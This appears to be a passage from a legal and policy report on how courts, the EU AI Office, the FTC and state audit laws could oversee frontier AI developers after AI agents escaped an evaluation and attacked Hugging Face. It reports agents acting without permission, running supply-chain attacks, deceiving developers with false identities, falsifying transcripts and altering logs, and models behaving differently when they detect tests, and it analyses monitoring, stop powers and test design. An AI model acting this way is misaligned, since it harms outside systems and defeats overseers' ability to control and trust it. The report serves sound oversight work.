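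7. Modification and expiry. Every six months, the reviewer may propose changes to the test, which take effect if the judge approves them. The order ends after two years unless the plaintiff shows that it is still needed.

Most of these clauses could take another form. The table shows how each would look as a performance, design or process order.

| Clause | Performance order | Design order | Process order |
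|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Models above a measured level of hacking skill | Models with named tools | Models that a written risk review selects |
| Forbidden outcome | Attempted break-ins stay below a set rate | No route from test machines to the internet | Staff investigate and report every attempt |
| Test and threshold | No failures in 3,000 runs | Named barriers are in place and working | Developer answers the reviewer's findings before going on |
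| Reviewer's access | Reviewer can reproduce the developer's results | Permanent account and unalterable records | Developer answers requests within two days |
| New models | Each meets the same threshold | Each runs behind the same barriers | Each goes through the same review |
| Power to stop a run | Stop within 30 minutes of an alarm | Automatic cut-off | A named person on duty decides and records why |
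| Modification and expiry | Ends after a set number of models pass | Ends once the barriers have worked for a set time | Ends after a set number of clean audits |

### Which systems, and what counts as a break-in

A developer's own policies are a poor starting point for the first clause. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to externally deployed models, and to internal ones only in some cases. With that wording, the parties would have argued over whether the order covered the research model behind the July attack, so the draft applies to models whether or not they have been released.

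A measured level of hacking skill would be a more precise limit, because it would exclude weak models that happen to run code. But developers and outsiders do not yet share a measure of capability. In December OpenAI proposed common capability limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies, and that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures. A definition based on tools is cruder, but a reviewer can apply it by looking at the system. It would cover thousands of small experimental models, so a sensible judge would probably exempt those below a stated size.

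The second clause defines permission because it has been unclear in practice what counts as permission. When the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, the model often asked for permission to attack and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reported that the model sometimes treated this reply as approval. In July, one agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". Without a definition of permission, the developer could argue that neither model had broken the order.

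Written as a design order, the second clause would require the developer to keep test machines off the internet. OpenAI now takes a similar approach, writing in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that frontier training should take place with no live internet access. Compliance is easy to check on paper, but OpenAI had not given the agents internet access in July either. The order would need to require a barrier that withstands repeated attempts by strong models to get past it, and checking that would again require a test.

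A flat ban on break-ins would put the company in contempt for one failure in a million tasks. The demand in *Raine v. OpenAI* for refusals that users cannot get around has the same weakness. The judge could treat an attempt that the safeguards block as a reason to investigate, and penalize the company only for successful break-ins and for failing to stop or report an attempt.

### How much 3,000 clean runs would prove

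Suppose a model tries to break into an outside system with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no attempt in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence, the reviewer sets that chance at 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *p* is small

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean runs, the reviewer can say only that the rate is probably below 1 in 100. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean runs.

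That threshold is still permissive. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a model given a million tasks like those in the test would attempt about 1,000 break-ins. The true rate could be far lower, even zero, but the test would not show it. To lower the threshold to one in a million, the reviewer would need about three million clean runs.

Costs would rule that out. AISI tested two OpenAI models on a simulated company network. The median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra, and cost $429 and took 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At those prices, 3,000 runs would cost roughly $0.5 million to $1.3 million, and three million would cost $500 million to $1.3 billion. Shorter runs would be cheaper, but a test that stopped after an hour might never have exposed the problem, because the July attack came mainly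 from agents that worked on their tasks for an exceptionally long time.

Requiring a perfect score would also reject some models that are well within the threshold. A model that fails once in 10,000 runs has a tenth of the maximum failure rate, but it would fail this test about a quarter of the time. If the reviewer instead ran the test 4,750 times and allowed one failure, a model at the threshold would have the same chance of passing, and a safer model would have a better chance than before.

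| True rate of attempted break-ins | Chance of passing: no failures in 3,000 runs | Chance of passing: at most one in 4,750 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 22% | 31% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 92% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% | 99.9% |

The longer test costs about 60% more, which is probably worth it to avoid holding back a safe model by chance. The order would also have to restrict repeat tests. A model exactly at the threshold has a 5% chance of passing each time, so a developer that could try ten times would have a 40% chance of passing at least once. After a failure, the developer should have to change the model and explain the change before the reviewer tests it again on new tasks.

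These calculations assume independent runs on a fair sample of tasks. If the reviewer wrote 30 scenarios and ran each one 100 times, and the model's behaviour depended almost entirely on the scenario, the test would provide only about 30 independent observations, and the upper bound would be 3/30, or 10%, instead of 0.1%. The reviewer therefore needs many different scenarios, including impossible ones, since the unsolved tasks produced most of the discussion in July. Failures in real use may not be independent either. Once the July agents could share discoveries, hundreds of them joined the same attack, so an average rate is a poor guide to how large the worst incident could be.

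Rule 65(d) requires an order to state its terms specifically, but a developer that knows the test tasks can train its model to pass them. The order could state the number of tasks, the kinds of system they involve, how the reviewer scores an attempt and how long each run lasts, but keep the individual tasks secret until the test is over.

### Two tests of the same model

OpenAI built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks. It gave a model opportunities to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that protect the public version, attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests. OpenAI reported on September 1 that GPT-6 Astra never did. A court that had adopted this test would have had good reason to let Astra go ahead.

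But four weeks later, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that Astra completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of simulated runs. In such an attack, the attacker plants harmful code in software that other people will install. GPT-5.6 Sol completed one in 6.3% of its runs, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. Astra's rate is nearly 300 times the limit in the illustrative order. Astra also invented false identities to deceive software developers.

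Chance is a poor explanation for the difference, because a model that fails 29.2% of the time would complete even 20 runs without a failure only about once in 1,000 attempts. More likely, the scenarios differed in ways that affected the model's behavior. OpenAI had strengthened its training after July, so Astra was probably most reliable in situations that resembled the July attack. In September the company amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's testing, to add that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". A plaintiff's lawyer could quote that line to challenge any test that found no failures.

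AISI's result is also limited because an AI model simulated everything that Astra saw, and Astra may have detected this. If so, it might have attacked more freely than it would in reality, because nothing was at stake, or behaved better because it was being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that studies deception by AI models, reported that models sometimes recognize tests and take fewer covert actions when they do. A reviewer therefore cannot assume that a simulation shows a model's worst or best behavior.

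The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's guidelines for safer training propose tracking how often a model recognizes that it is being tested, and blocking progress if the rate exceeds a set level. A judge could adopt that idea by having the reviewer count only runs in which the model's written reasoning shows no sign that it recognized the test. If half the runs showed such signs, the reviewer would need twice as many runs. But a model may recognize a test without writing that down, and discarding some runs could make the remaining sample less representative.

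The order also has to state which safeguards are on during the test. AISI switched off the filters that would normally block Astra's attacks. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise other systems in ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the public ChatGPT's software and instructions. A test with all safeguards on may therefore be the best guide to the risk from ordinary customer use. But OpenAI had not applied those protections to the July evaluations, so the reviewer also needs results without them to judge the risk from internal work.

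Scoring can be just as important. METR published three values for the length of task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete in June 2026, and did not consider them robust. An order that refers to such a result must state in advance which scoring rule decides whether the model passes.

Some problems appear only when a model is used for real work. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured and that appeared during limited internal use of a long-running model. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and then restored limited access. A court should treat a passed test as permission to proceed under monitoring, which may reveal problems the test missed.

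### Models change faster than courts act

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 in April. GPT-5.6 Sol was in use by July, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. It planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it, and AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra by December 1. That makes six models in about nine months, including the shelved one.

Courts sometimes act quickly. Jane Doe obtained an order about one ChatGPT account within four days of suing, but that order did not require anyone to understand the model. Meta and the Justice Department needed more than six months after their settlement to agree on targets for housing ads. New Mexico obtained its order on Facebook and Instagram 32 months after it sued. A developer working at OpenAI's recent pace would produce roughly twenty models in 32 months, so an order that named GPT-5.6 Sol would be obsolete long before it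 took effect.

A newer model can also be worse. According to a Wall Street Journal interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the shelved model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more inclined to push ahead without asking permission. A pass for GPT-6 Astra would therefore have been little evidence that GPT-6.1 Astra was safe, though both came out of the same programme within weeks of each other.

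Capabilities also change between models, so a test environment that safely contained GPT-5.6 Sol might not contain its successors. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on AISI's simulated company network, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. AISI had switched off some defences and nobody was monitoring the network, so these results don't show that the models could break into any well-protected company.

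The illustrative order therefore requires a test before each new stage. If a developer built six models a year and each went through three stages, the reviewer would need 18 tests. At 4,750 runs per test and the prices above, the tests would cost about $14 million to $37 million a year. A large developer could afford this, but a small one would struggle to.

The rule about "any further training" is too strict as drafted. Reinforcement learning changes a model continuously, so read literally, the rule would require a new test after every step. The order could require full tests only between stages, with shorter checks at fixed intervals during training. It should also let a developer install an urgent safety correction first and test it afterwards. Otherwise a faulty model could stay in use while its replacement waited for approval.

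A fixed test would also go out of date during the two years of the order. OpenAI relies heavily on reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, and says that this monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable, InfoCom reported. If the order required this monitoring by name, it could keep requiring a method that no longer worked. The seventh clause lets the reviewer propose a replacement, but six months is a long wait when a new model may arrive within weeks. A better version would let the parties agree to adopt a stricter test immediately and send only disputes to the judge.

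### Binding the developer's process

A court could also require the developer to follow certain steps with every model. The July failure strongly supports this approach, because OpenAI already had evidence of trouble in May. If OpenAI had been required to investigate unauthorized internet access, tell the managers responsible, and stop similar work until they approved a restart, it could have prevented the attack without any agreed measure of how safe the model was.

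Several steps of this kind produce numbers that a reviewer can check. OpenAI replayed its records of the July attack through its new monitoring system, which raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The result is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because OpenAI had used what it learned from the attack to improve its monitoring. An incident in September is better evidence for the monitoring, although the barrier failed and a model reached the live internet during training. The system flagged the model within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

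A developer could meet the 30-minute deadline in the sixth clause by wrongly dismissing alarms. To catch this, the reviewer should read a sample of the dismissed alarms and occasionally stage a harmless breach without warning the staff on duty. PG&E's tree-clearing programme had a similar problem, because the company counted the miles it cleared without asking whether the work reduced the danger.

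Monitoring is also expensive. OpenAI estimated that it adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. A company under pressure from competitors would be tempted to cut that cost, and an order would make it harder to do so quietly. The order wouldn't bind its competitors, though, so they could still save the money.

The most intrusive part of the clause lets the reviewer stop a run without a judge's approval, because a judge could not hear both sides in 30 minutes. A temporary stop is usually less harmful than the power cuts in the PG&E case. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training and can resume from one, so they mainly lose time and computing power. Stopping a model that hospitals or companies already use could do much more damage, so the 72-hour power should cover only training and testing. The developer's consent would make this power easier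 to defend in court, because the D.C. Circuit in 1998 limited what a judge may delegate to an outsider.

### Requiring a safety case

A process order can specify steps but may not show whether they together provide adequate protection. A safety case addresses this by requiring the developer to set out its whole argument that the protection is adequate. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the method to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed it for decisions about both developing and deploying AI models.

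On September 28, 2026, OpenAI went further than it had before by writing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover only this stage of training, not the later use of a model inside or outside the company.

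A safety case for the July evaluation might have begun with the claim that the agents could not harm outside systems. Four claims would have supported it: the agents had no route to the internet, they could not communicate, monitoring would catch them if they tried, and staff could stop them in time. The developer would have had to give evidence for each. The monitoring claim would have failed at once, because OpenAI was not running its reasoning monitors on those evaluations.

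The claim about the internet shows how a safety case can mislead. OpenAI had tested the closed environment and believed that it worked, so a reviewer might well have accepted the claim in early May. By the end of the month, a team had seen evidence that the claim was false. To keep the safety case current, the order should require the developer to report any evidence against a claim within a day or two, and to suspend work that depends on that claim until the reviewer has accepted a revised argument.

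In November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Both bodies are part of the organization that benefits from going ahead. A court could leave this system in place but require the developer to give each safety case to the independent reviewer and answer objections in writing.

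Requiring a safety case would suit changing technology better than a fixed threshold, because the developer would write a new argument for each new model. But the developer also knows far more than the reviewer about what that argument leaves out, and there is no agreed standard for how strong a safety case must be. A judge could require a complete document and a proper answer to every objection, but would still need some test results to decide whether to believe it. The best order would probably combine a safety case with a revised form of the numerical test. A model that failed the test could not move to the next stage, and a pass would be one piece of evidence in the safety case.

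### What the reviewer would need

The August investigation is a useful precedent for access, but it was much narrower than a court would need. OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 agent transcripts and let them speak to staff. Greenblatt wrote that the investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the company's plans for repair. A court's reviewer would have to examine all three. Almost all the data came from July 7 to 13, although agents had been using message boards since May.

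METR has said that a full investigation should establish which models and safeguards were involved, whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the planned repairs would work. That could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI might finish another model in the meantime, so the reviewer would need access before anything went wrong. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) lists what companies could share before a major training run, including its dates, computing power, training data and expected capabilities. An order could require the developer to send the reviewer these details 30 days before such a run.

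The records also have to be reliable. Agents had deliberately put false outputs in more than 7% of the transcripts that the investigators received. These all appear to have been tests that were easy to notice. Agents also altered some activity logs, though the investigators saw no successful change to the original source of the transcripts. OpenAI has since recommended storing transcripts where nobody can edit them, and the fourth clause should explicitly require this.

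Nobody is likely to have all the skills this work demands, so the reviewer would need a team with:

- security specialists who can recognize a new kind of attack in the records;
- machine-learning researchers who can trace behaviour back to training;
- statisticians who can design a fair sample of tasks;
- engineers who can run thousands of agents without letting them escape;
- investigators who can interview staff and write findings that a judge can use.

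The tests would also need a lot of computing power. If each run used the median number of tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, 3,000 runs would produce or process about 219 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that models handle. The reviewer would probably have to use the developer's computers, since no developer would willingly hand over an unreleased model's parameters. The order should reserve a stated amount of computing power for the reviewer, so that the developer cannot delay a test by claiming that its machines are busy.

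Testing is itself dangerous. The July attack happened during an evaluation. A full simulation like AISI's removes that danger but makes the test less realistic. The reviewer could test every model in simulation first and use an isolated physical network only for the models that pass.

Some members of the team would probably need security clearances, because they would learn about unknown weaknesses in widely used software. Astra found and used two such weaknesses during a single OpenAI evaluation. Some records might also be classified if the developer worked with defence or intelligence agencies. A judge can seal documents, but the executive branch grants clearances, so a government that disliked the order could slow it down. AISI already has much of the necessary expertise, but it is part of the British government, so an American court could not compel it to take part.

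Conflicts of interest would be hard to avoid because the field is small. Many qualified people have worked for a frontier developer, own shares in one or hope to join one. An employee of a competitor might benefit from delaying the model. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation, but it depended on the company for access. Evaluators who worked inside a company for years would see more than those who visited briefly, but they would also have more reason to stay on good terms with the company.

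The developer could pay for the team's two years of full-time work through an account that the court controls, with a budget that does not depend on the findings. Team members could sell their shares in AI companies and accept a ban of six months or a year on working for the developer or its competitors afterwards. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private profession of assessors from scratch. But an agency that uses the developer's models, or wants them for national security, also has a conflict of interest.

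No team could read all 219 billion tokens of transcripts, so the reviewer would need AI models to search them. The most capable models come from the developer under review and its competitors, which creates another conflict of interest. The reviewer could use models from at least two companies, hide known examples of misconduct in the transcripts, and measure how many each model finds.

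## Regulators, statutory audits and voluntary evaluators as other routes to outside review

A judge who issued an order like the illustrative one would have to approve a safety test, find a team of reviewers and secure computers for them to use. By late 2026, regulators, state legislatures and AI companies had set up other forms of outside review, some of which might make a court order unnecessary or at least supply the standards and qualified reviewers that a court lacks.

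### The European Commission's powers

The European Union comes closest to having a regulator for frontier AI. Its AI Act sets rules for general-purpose AI models. On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce them through its AI Office. Developers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

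The Commission can take increasingly forceful steps:

- It can demand documents and information from a developer.
- It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission's *Article 92* explains that it can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.
- It can require a developer to comply with the Act or to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall the model, under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures*.
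- It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

For a developer with €40 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be €1.2 billion. But Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, quoted in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), thinks companies have more to fear from an instruction to stop using a system until they can prove it complies.

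The Act also has something like a consent decree. Before requiring a measure, the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers commitments that would deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. It doesn't need a court's approval or proof that the model has already hurt someone.

A developer can ask the EU's General Court to annul a binding Commission decision, and can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The decision stays in force in the meantime unless the judges suspend it. On complex technical questions, the judges generally check whether the Commission followed the correct procedure, got its facts right and avoided a manifest error. Unlike Judge Biedscheid in New Mexico, who had to design a remedy, they review one the Commission has designed and do not choose the safeguards themselves. They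 have more freedom over fines, which they can cancel, reduce or increase.

### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Some concerned safety, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI and Claude's developer, Anthropic, as Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* reported. Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organizations' systems during tests.

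By late November the Commission had sent both companies further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). No evaluation, required measure or fine had been reported. The Commission moved quickly for a new regulator, but OpenAI released or tested several models in the same months. An open letter described by Uuk urged EU leaders to support the full range of enforcement and to build the capacity to verify what developers declare about themselves.

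It is also unclear whether the Act covers the kind of failure that prompted these questions. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. That could exclude the research model behind most of the July attack on Hugging Face. The Commission could reply that developers of the most advanced models must manage risks throughout a model's life, including during development. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified this as an open question in the inquiry. The illustrative court order avoids that question by covering every model with tools, released or not.

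An injured person cannot easily start this process. Help Net Security explains that the public complaints tool does not cover the duties of general-purpose model developers. A company that builds on another developer's model can complain about that developer, and an insider can report anonymously, but the Commission decides whether to act. By contrast, Jane Doe had a court order four days after she sued OpenAI.

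The European rules could still help an American judge. The Act comes with a voluntary code of practice that explains how developers can comply. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code but Meta has not. A company that has promised to take a precaution in Europe will find it hard to convince an American court that the same precaution is unworkable.

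### An agency order with an outside assessor

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Office, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in almost any industry. It often settles a case by issuing an order that the company accepts and that typically lasts twenty years. The company hires an outside assessor, who reports to the agency every two years. No judge supervises the order. If the company breaks it, the government can sue for civil penalties, which the FTC generally cannot get for a first unfair or deceptive practice.

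The agency's experience with Facebook shows how much an outside review depends on the assessor's instructions. A 2012 order required the company to run a privacy programme and have an assessor review it. The accounting firm PwC concluded that the programme's controls were working effectively from early 2015 to early 2017. During that period, Facebook learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data about tens of millions of users through a personality quiz. PwC had assessed whether the controls worked as designed, so a favourable result did not rule out a serious failure that they had missed.

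In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a much stricter order. This time a judge was involved, because the Justice Department had gone to court over violations of the first order. Facebook had to review the privacy risks of every new or changed product before launching it. The assessor needed the FTC's approval and had to gather evidence and test samples, instead of relying mainly on what managers said, as it could before. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had to certify compliance personally.

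In May 2023 the FTC announced that the new assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme. The agency accused Facebook, by then called Meta, of breaking its commitments, including by misleading parents about a messaging app for children. It proposed to bar Meta from profiting from the data of users under 18. It also proposed to block new products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the programme fully complied.

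Meta denied the accusations and went to court to stop the agency. It is unclear whether the FTC ever adopted the changes. The proposed freeze on new products resembles Florida's demand that OpenAI get approval for new models, but the FTC already had an assessor and a written list of duties to check. The stricter instructions probably explain why the second assessor reported more problems, although a change in Meta's conduct could have contributed.

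A similar order for an AI developer could require a safety review of each new model and let an assessor test the results. Assessments would need to happen much more often than every two years, and the FTC would first need a legal basis for the order.

### The FTC's inquiry into AI developers

The FTC opened an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. It confirmed the investigation on September 30. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reported that the agency sent civil subpoenas in October for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On October 26, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

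The agency had announced no action against either company by November 4, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). But Anthropic has warned prospective shareholders that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has said companies must answer for harm their chatbots cause. Infobae also reported his view that the records showed AI systems following instructions rather than acting on their own. This view makes it easier to hold a developer responsible, but it fits poorly with the July attack, in which the agents did things OpenAI had not asked them to do.

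Ferguson has also argued for a narrow reading of the agency's powers. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC penalized Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. Zweifel-Keegan recalls in *A view from DC* that Ferguson argued an unfair practice requires proof of a substantial injury that people could not avoid. An AI agent that breaks into a company's servers may injure that company without injuring any consumer. The FTC would have an easier case if a developer had advertised protections that did not exist.

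*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the inquiry also covers METR, the evaluator that investigated the July attack. The agency may only want METR's records, but evaluators that expect subpoenas may be more careful about what they write down, or may refuse to investigate incidents. A court that appointed a reviewer could reduce this problem by deciding in advance who may see the reviewer's notes.

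### State laws and the first compulsory audits

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks that explain how they identify and address catastrophic risks. Illinois SB 315 also requires an annual independent audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Illinois law's definitions and thresholds closely follow those of the other two states.

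| | Illinois SB 315 | New York RAISE Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main developers covered | Revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Much the same | Much the same |
| What is checked | An outside auditor checks compliance every year | The developer reports on itself | The developer reports on itself |
| Who can sue | State attorney general | State attorney general | State attorney general |
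| Start date | January 1, 2027 for some duties, January 1, 2028 for audits | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2026 |

WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reported that New York requires one audit when a developer first becomes large enough for the law to apply. But Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* finds no equivalent of the Illinois audit in New York or California, and DLA Piper (2026) also calls Illinois the first state to require one.

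The Illinois framework must cover matters that were difficult to settle in the illustrative order. According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*, the developer must explain how it handles risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around its controls. It must also explain how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new review. A judge could start from that explanation instead of requiring a new test after "any further training".

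Because the developer writes the framework, it can set a lenient limit, comply with it and receive a clean audit, much as PG&E met the weak targets in its state-approved wildfire plan. A stricter audit would depend more on the auditor's judgment. TechNet, an industry group, objected that the law would make private auditors reach "highly subjective determinations", WTOP News reported. Auditors need little subjective judgment to check whether a developer ran a promised test, but they need a great deal to decide whether the test was good enough, and the profession has no settled standard for that.

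Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins. A company with $40 billion in annual revenue takes in $3 million about every 40 minutes. Publicity may matter more than the fines. The developer must publish a redacted summary of each audit and give the full report to the attorney general and the state's emergency agency, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

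Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes new California laws that create a process for validating AI auditors. SB 813 originally proposed letting private bodies approved by the attorney general certify AI models, and giving developers of certified models a defence in some injury lawsuits. An early draft of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency from January 2027 and let the public report misconduct. It is unclear how much of either draft was kept, who may sue, or when each duty begins. An official list of auditors would help a judge choose between candidates proposed by the two sides. But a legal defence based on certification could make it harder for an injured person to obtain a court order at all.

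### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to embed outside evaluators and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could see a model during training, before anything went wrong, whereas the investigators of the July attack arrived weeks after it.

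Seventeen days later President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to maintain internal controls, have an internal team check them, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The auditor assesses whether the "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or a single testing method. PwC's assessments of Facebook show that an audit of a company's own controls may reveal little.

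The accord is voluntary, so nobody can sue a company simply for breaking it. The pledges on embedded evaluators are also only public promises, unless a company signs a contract with an evaluator. Even then, the evaluator would have to sue the company to enforce it, and could lose its access by doing so.

Other laws can make some of these promises risky to break. If a company tells customers that an independent auditor has checked its safeguards when none has, the FTC or a state attorney general could treat the claim as deceptive. From January 2027, Illinois will also prohibit material misrepresentations about catastrophic risk or compliance with a safety framework. Once Anthropic sells shares to the public, investors could sue it over false statements about its audits. These laws punish misleading statements, so a company that openly abandoned its pledge would usually not be liable under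 them.

The accord's signatories also plan to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring warns that this may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. A standard that a legislature or court imposes carries less of this risk, because the companies did not agree on it among themselves.

### Agencies or courts

A good regulator has several advantages over a judge. It can employ permanent specialists and compare many developers. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that a scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office and national authorities. An agency can also set one rule for the whole industry, which addresses OpenAI's complaint that Florida wants to restrict only one company. If the law allows, an agency can act on a warning sign before anyone has a claim for damages.

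These advantages depend on the agency having enough power and being willing to use it. The FTC enforces a general consumer law, and its chairman also helps lead the president's new Super Intelligence Force. Soares reports that Trump has attacked European fines on American technology companies, and these attacks may make the European Commission more cautious. In the US, state attorneys general and injured people can sue without waiting for either agency. In October, eight states sued OpenAI over harm to minors while the FTC was still collecting documents.

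Courts can also press a company when its regulator is slow or undemanding, as Judge Alsup did with PG&E. The Philips decree divided the work more sensibly by leaving the technical decisions to the FDA. A regulator with access to unreleased frontier models would be a better source of routine standards than a court. An American court cannot yet count on having such a regulator, so it may have to use standards and reviewers from elsewhere.

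### Turning a standard or audit into a court order

Rule 65(d) would require a federal judge enforcing SB 315 or a developer's safety framework to write the relevant terms into the order itself. Courts are also often wary of orders that merely tell a defendant to obey the law.

Suppose a developer's framework promises that its monitoring will catch at least 95% of attempts by AI agents to escape from a test environment. In 2028 an Illinois auditor stages 100 harmless escapes and finds that the system missed 30. The attorney general receives the full report and sues. If the judge finds a violation, an order could

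- state the 95% requirement and define an escape;
- give the developer 60 days to fix the monitoring;
- require the auditor to repeat the test with new escapes;
- keep agents off the internet until the system passes.

The audit would have given the judge evidence, a measure and an auditor who already knew the system. The judge would not have to decide whether 95% was the ideal level of safety, because the developer had chosen it. But a developer that expects to be held to its own target may promise less next time, so the legislature or a regulator would need to set a minimum.

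Because the Illinois penalties that Latham & Watkins describes are fines, the attorney general might also have to use the state's consumer-protection statute to request a redesign. An injured person cannot sue under SB 315, but could try to use a published audit as evidence in an ordinary negligence case. The developer could cite a favourable audit in its defence. In either case, the judge would need to hear what the auditor had tested and what the developer had excluded from the audit.

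The auditor should not automatically become the court's reviewer, because the developer selects and pays the auditor. The judge could appoint someone else to repeat the most important tests, or keep the auditor but control the budget and require the auditor to report directly to the court. If the state later adopted a stricter standard, either side could ask the judge to modify the order under *Rufo*.

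The first Illinois audits will not begin until 2028. Before then, a judge would have to work with the frameworks that developers publish, the commitments they have made in Europe and whatever test results the parties can obtain through the lawsuit.

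## How far courts can judge technical risk: the cases compared

A judge who borrows a standard from a developer or a regulator still has to decide whether it is good enough, and in an AI case the experts may well disagree. The table compares how courts have handled technical questions. The last row describes a request that no court had granted.

| Case | Harm | Measure, and who wrote it | Reviewer | Length of order and life of product | Main sanction | Known result |
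|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
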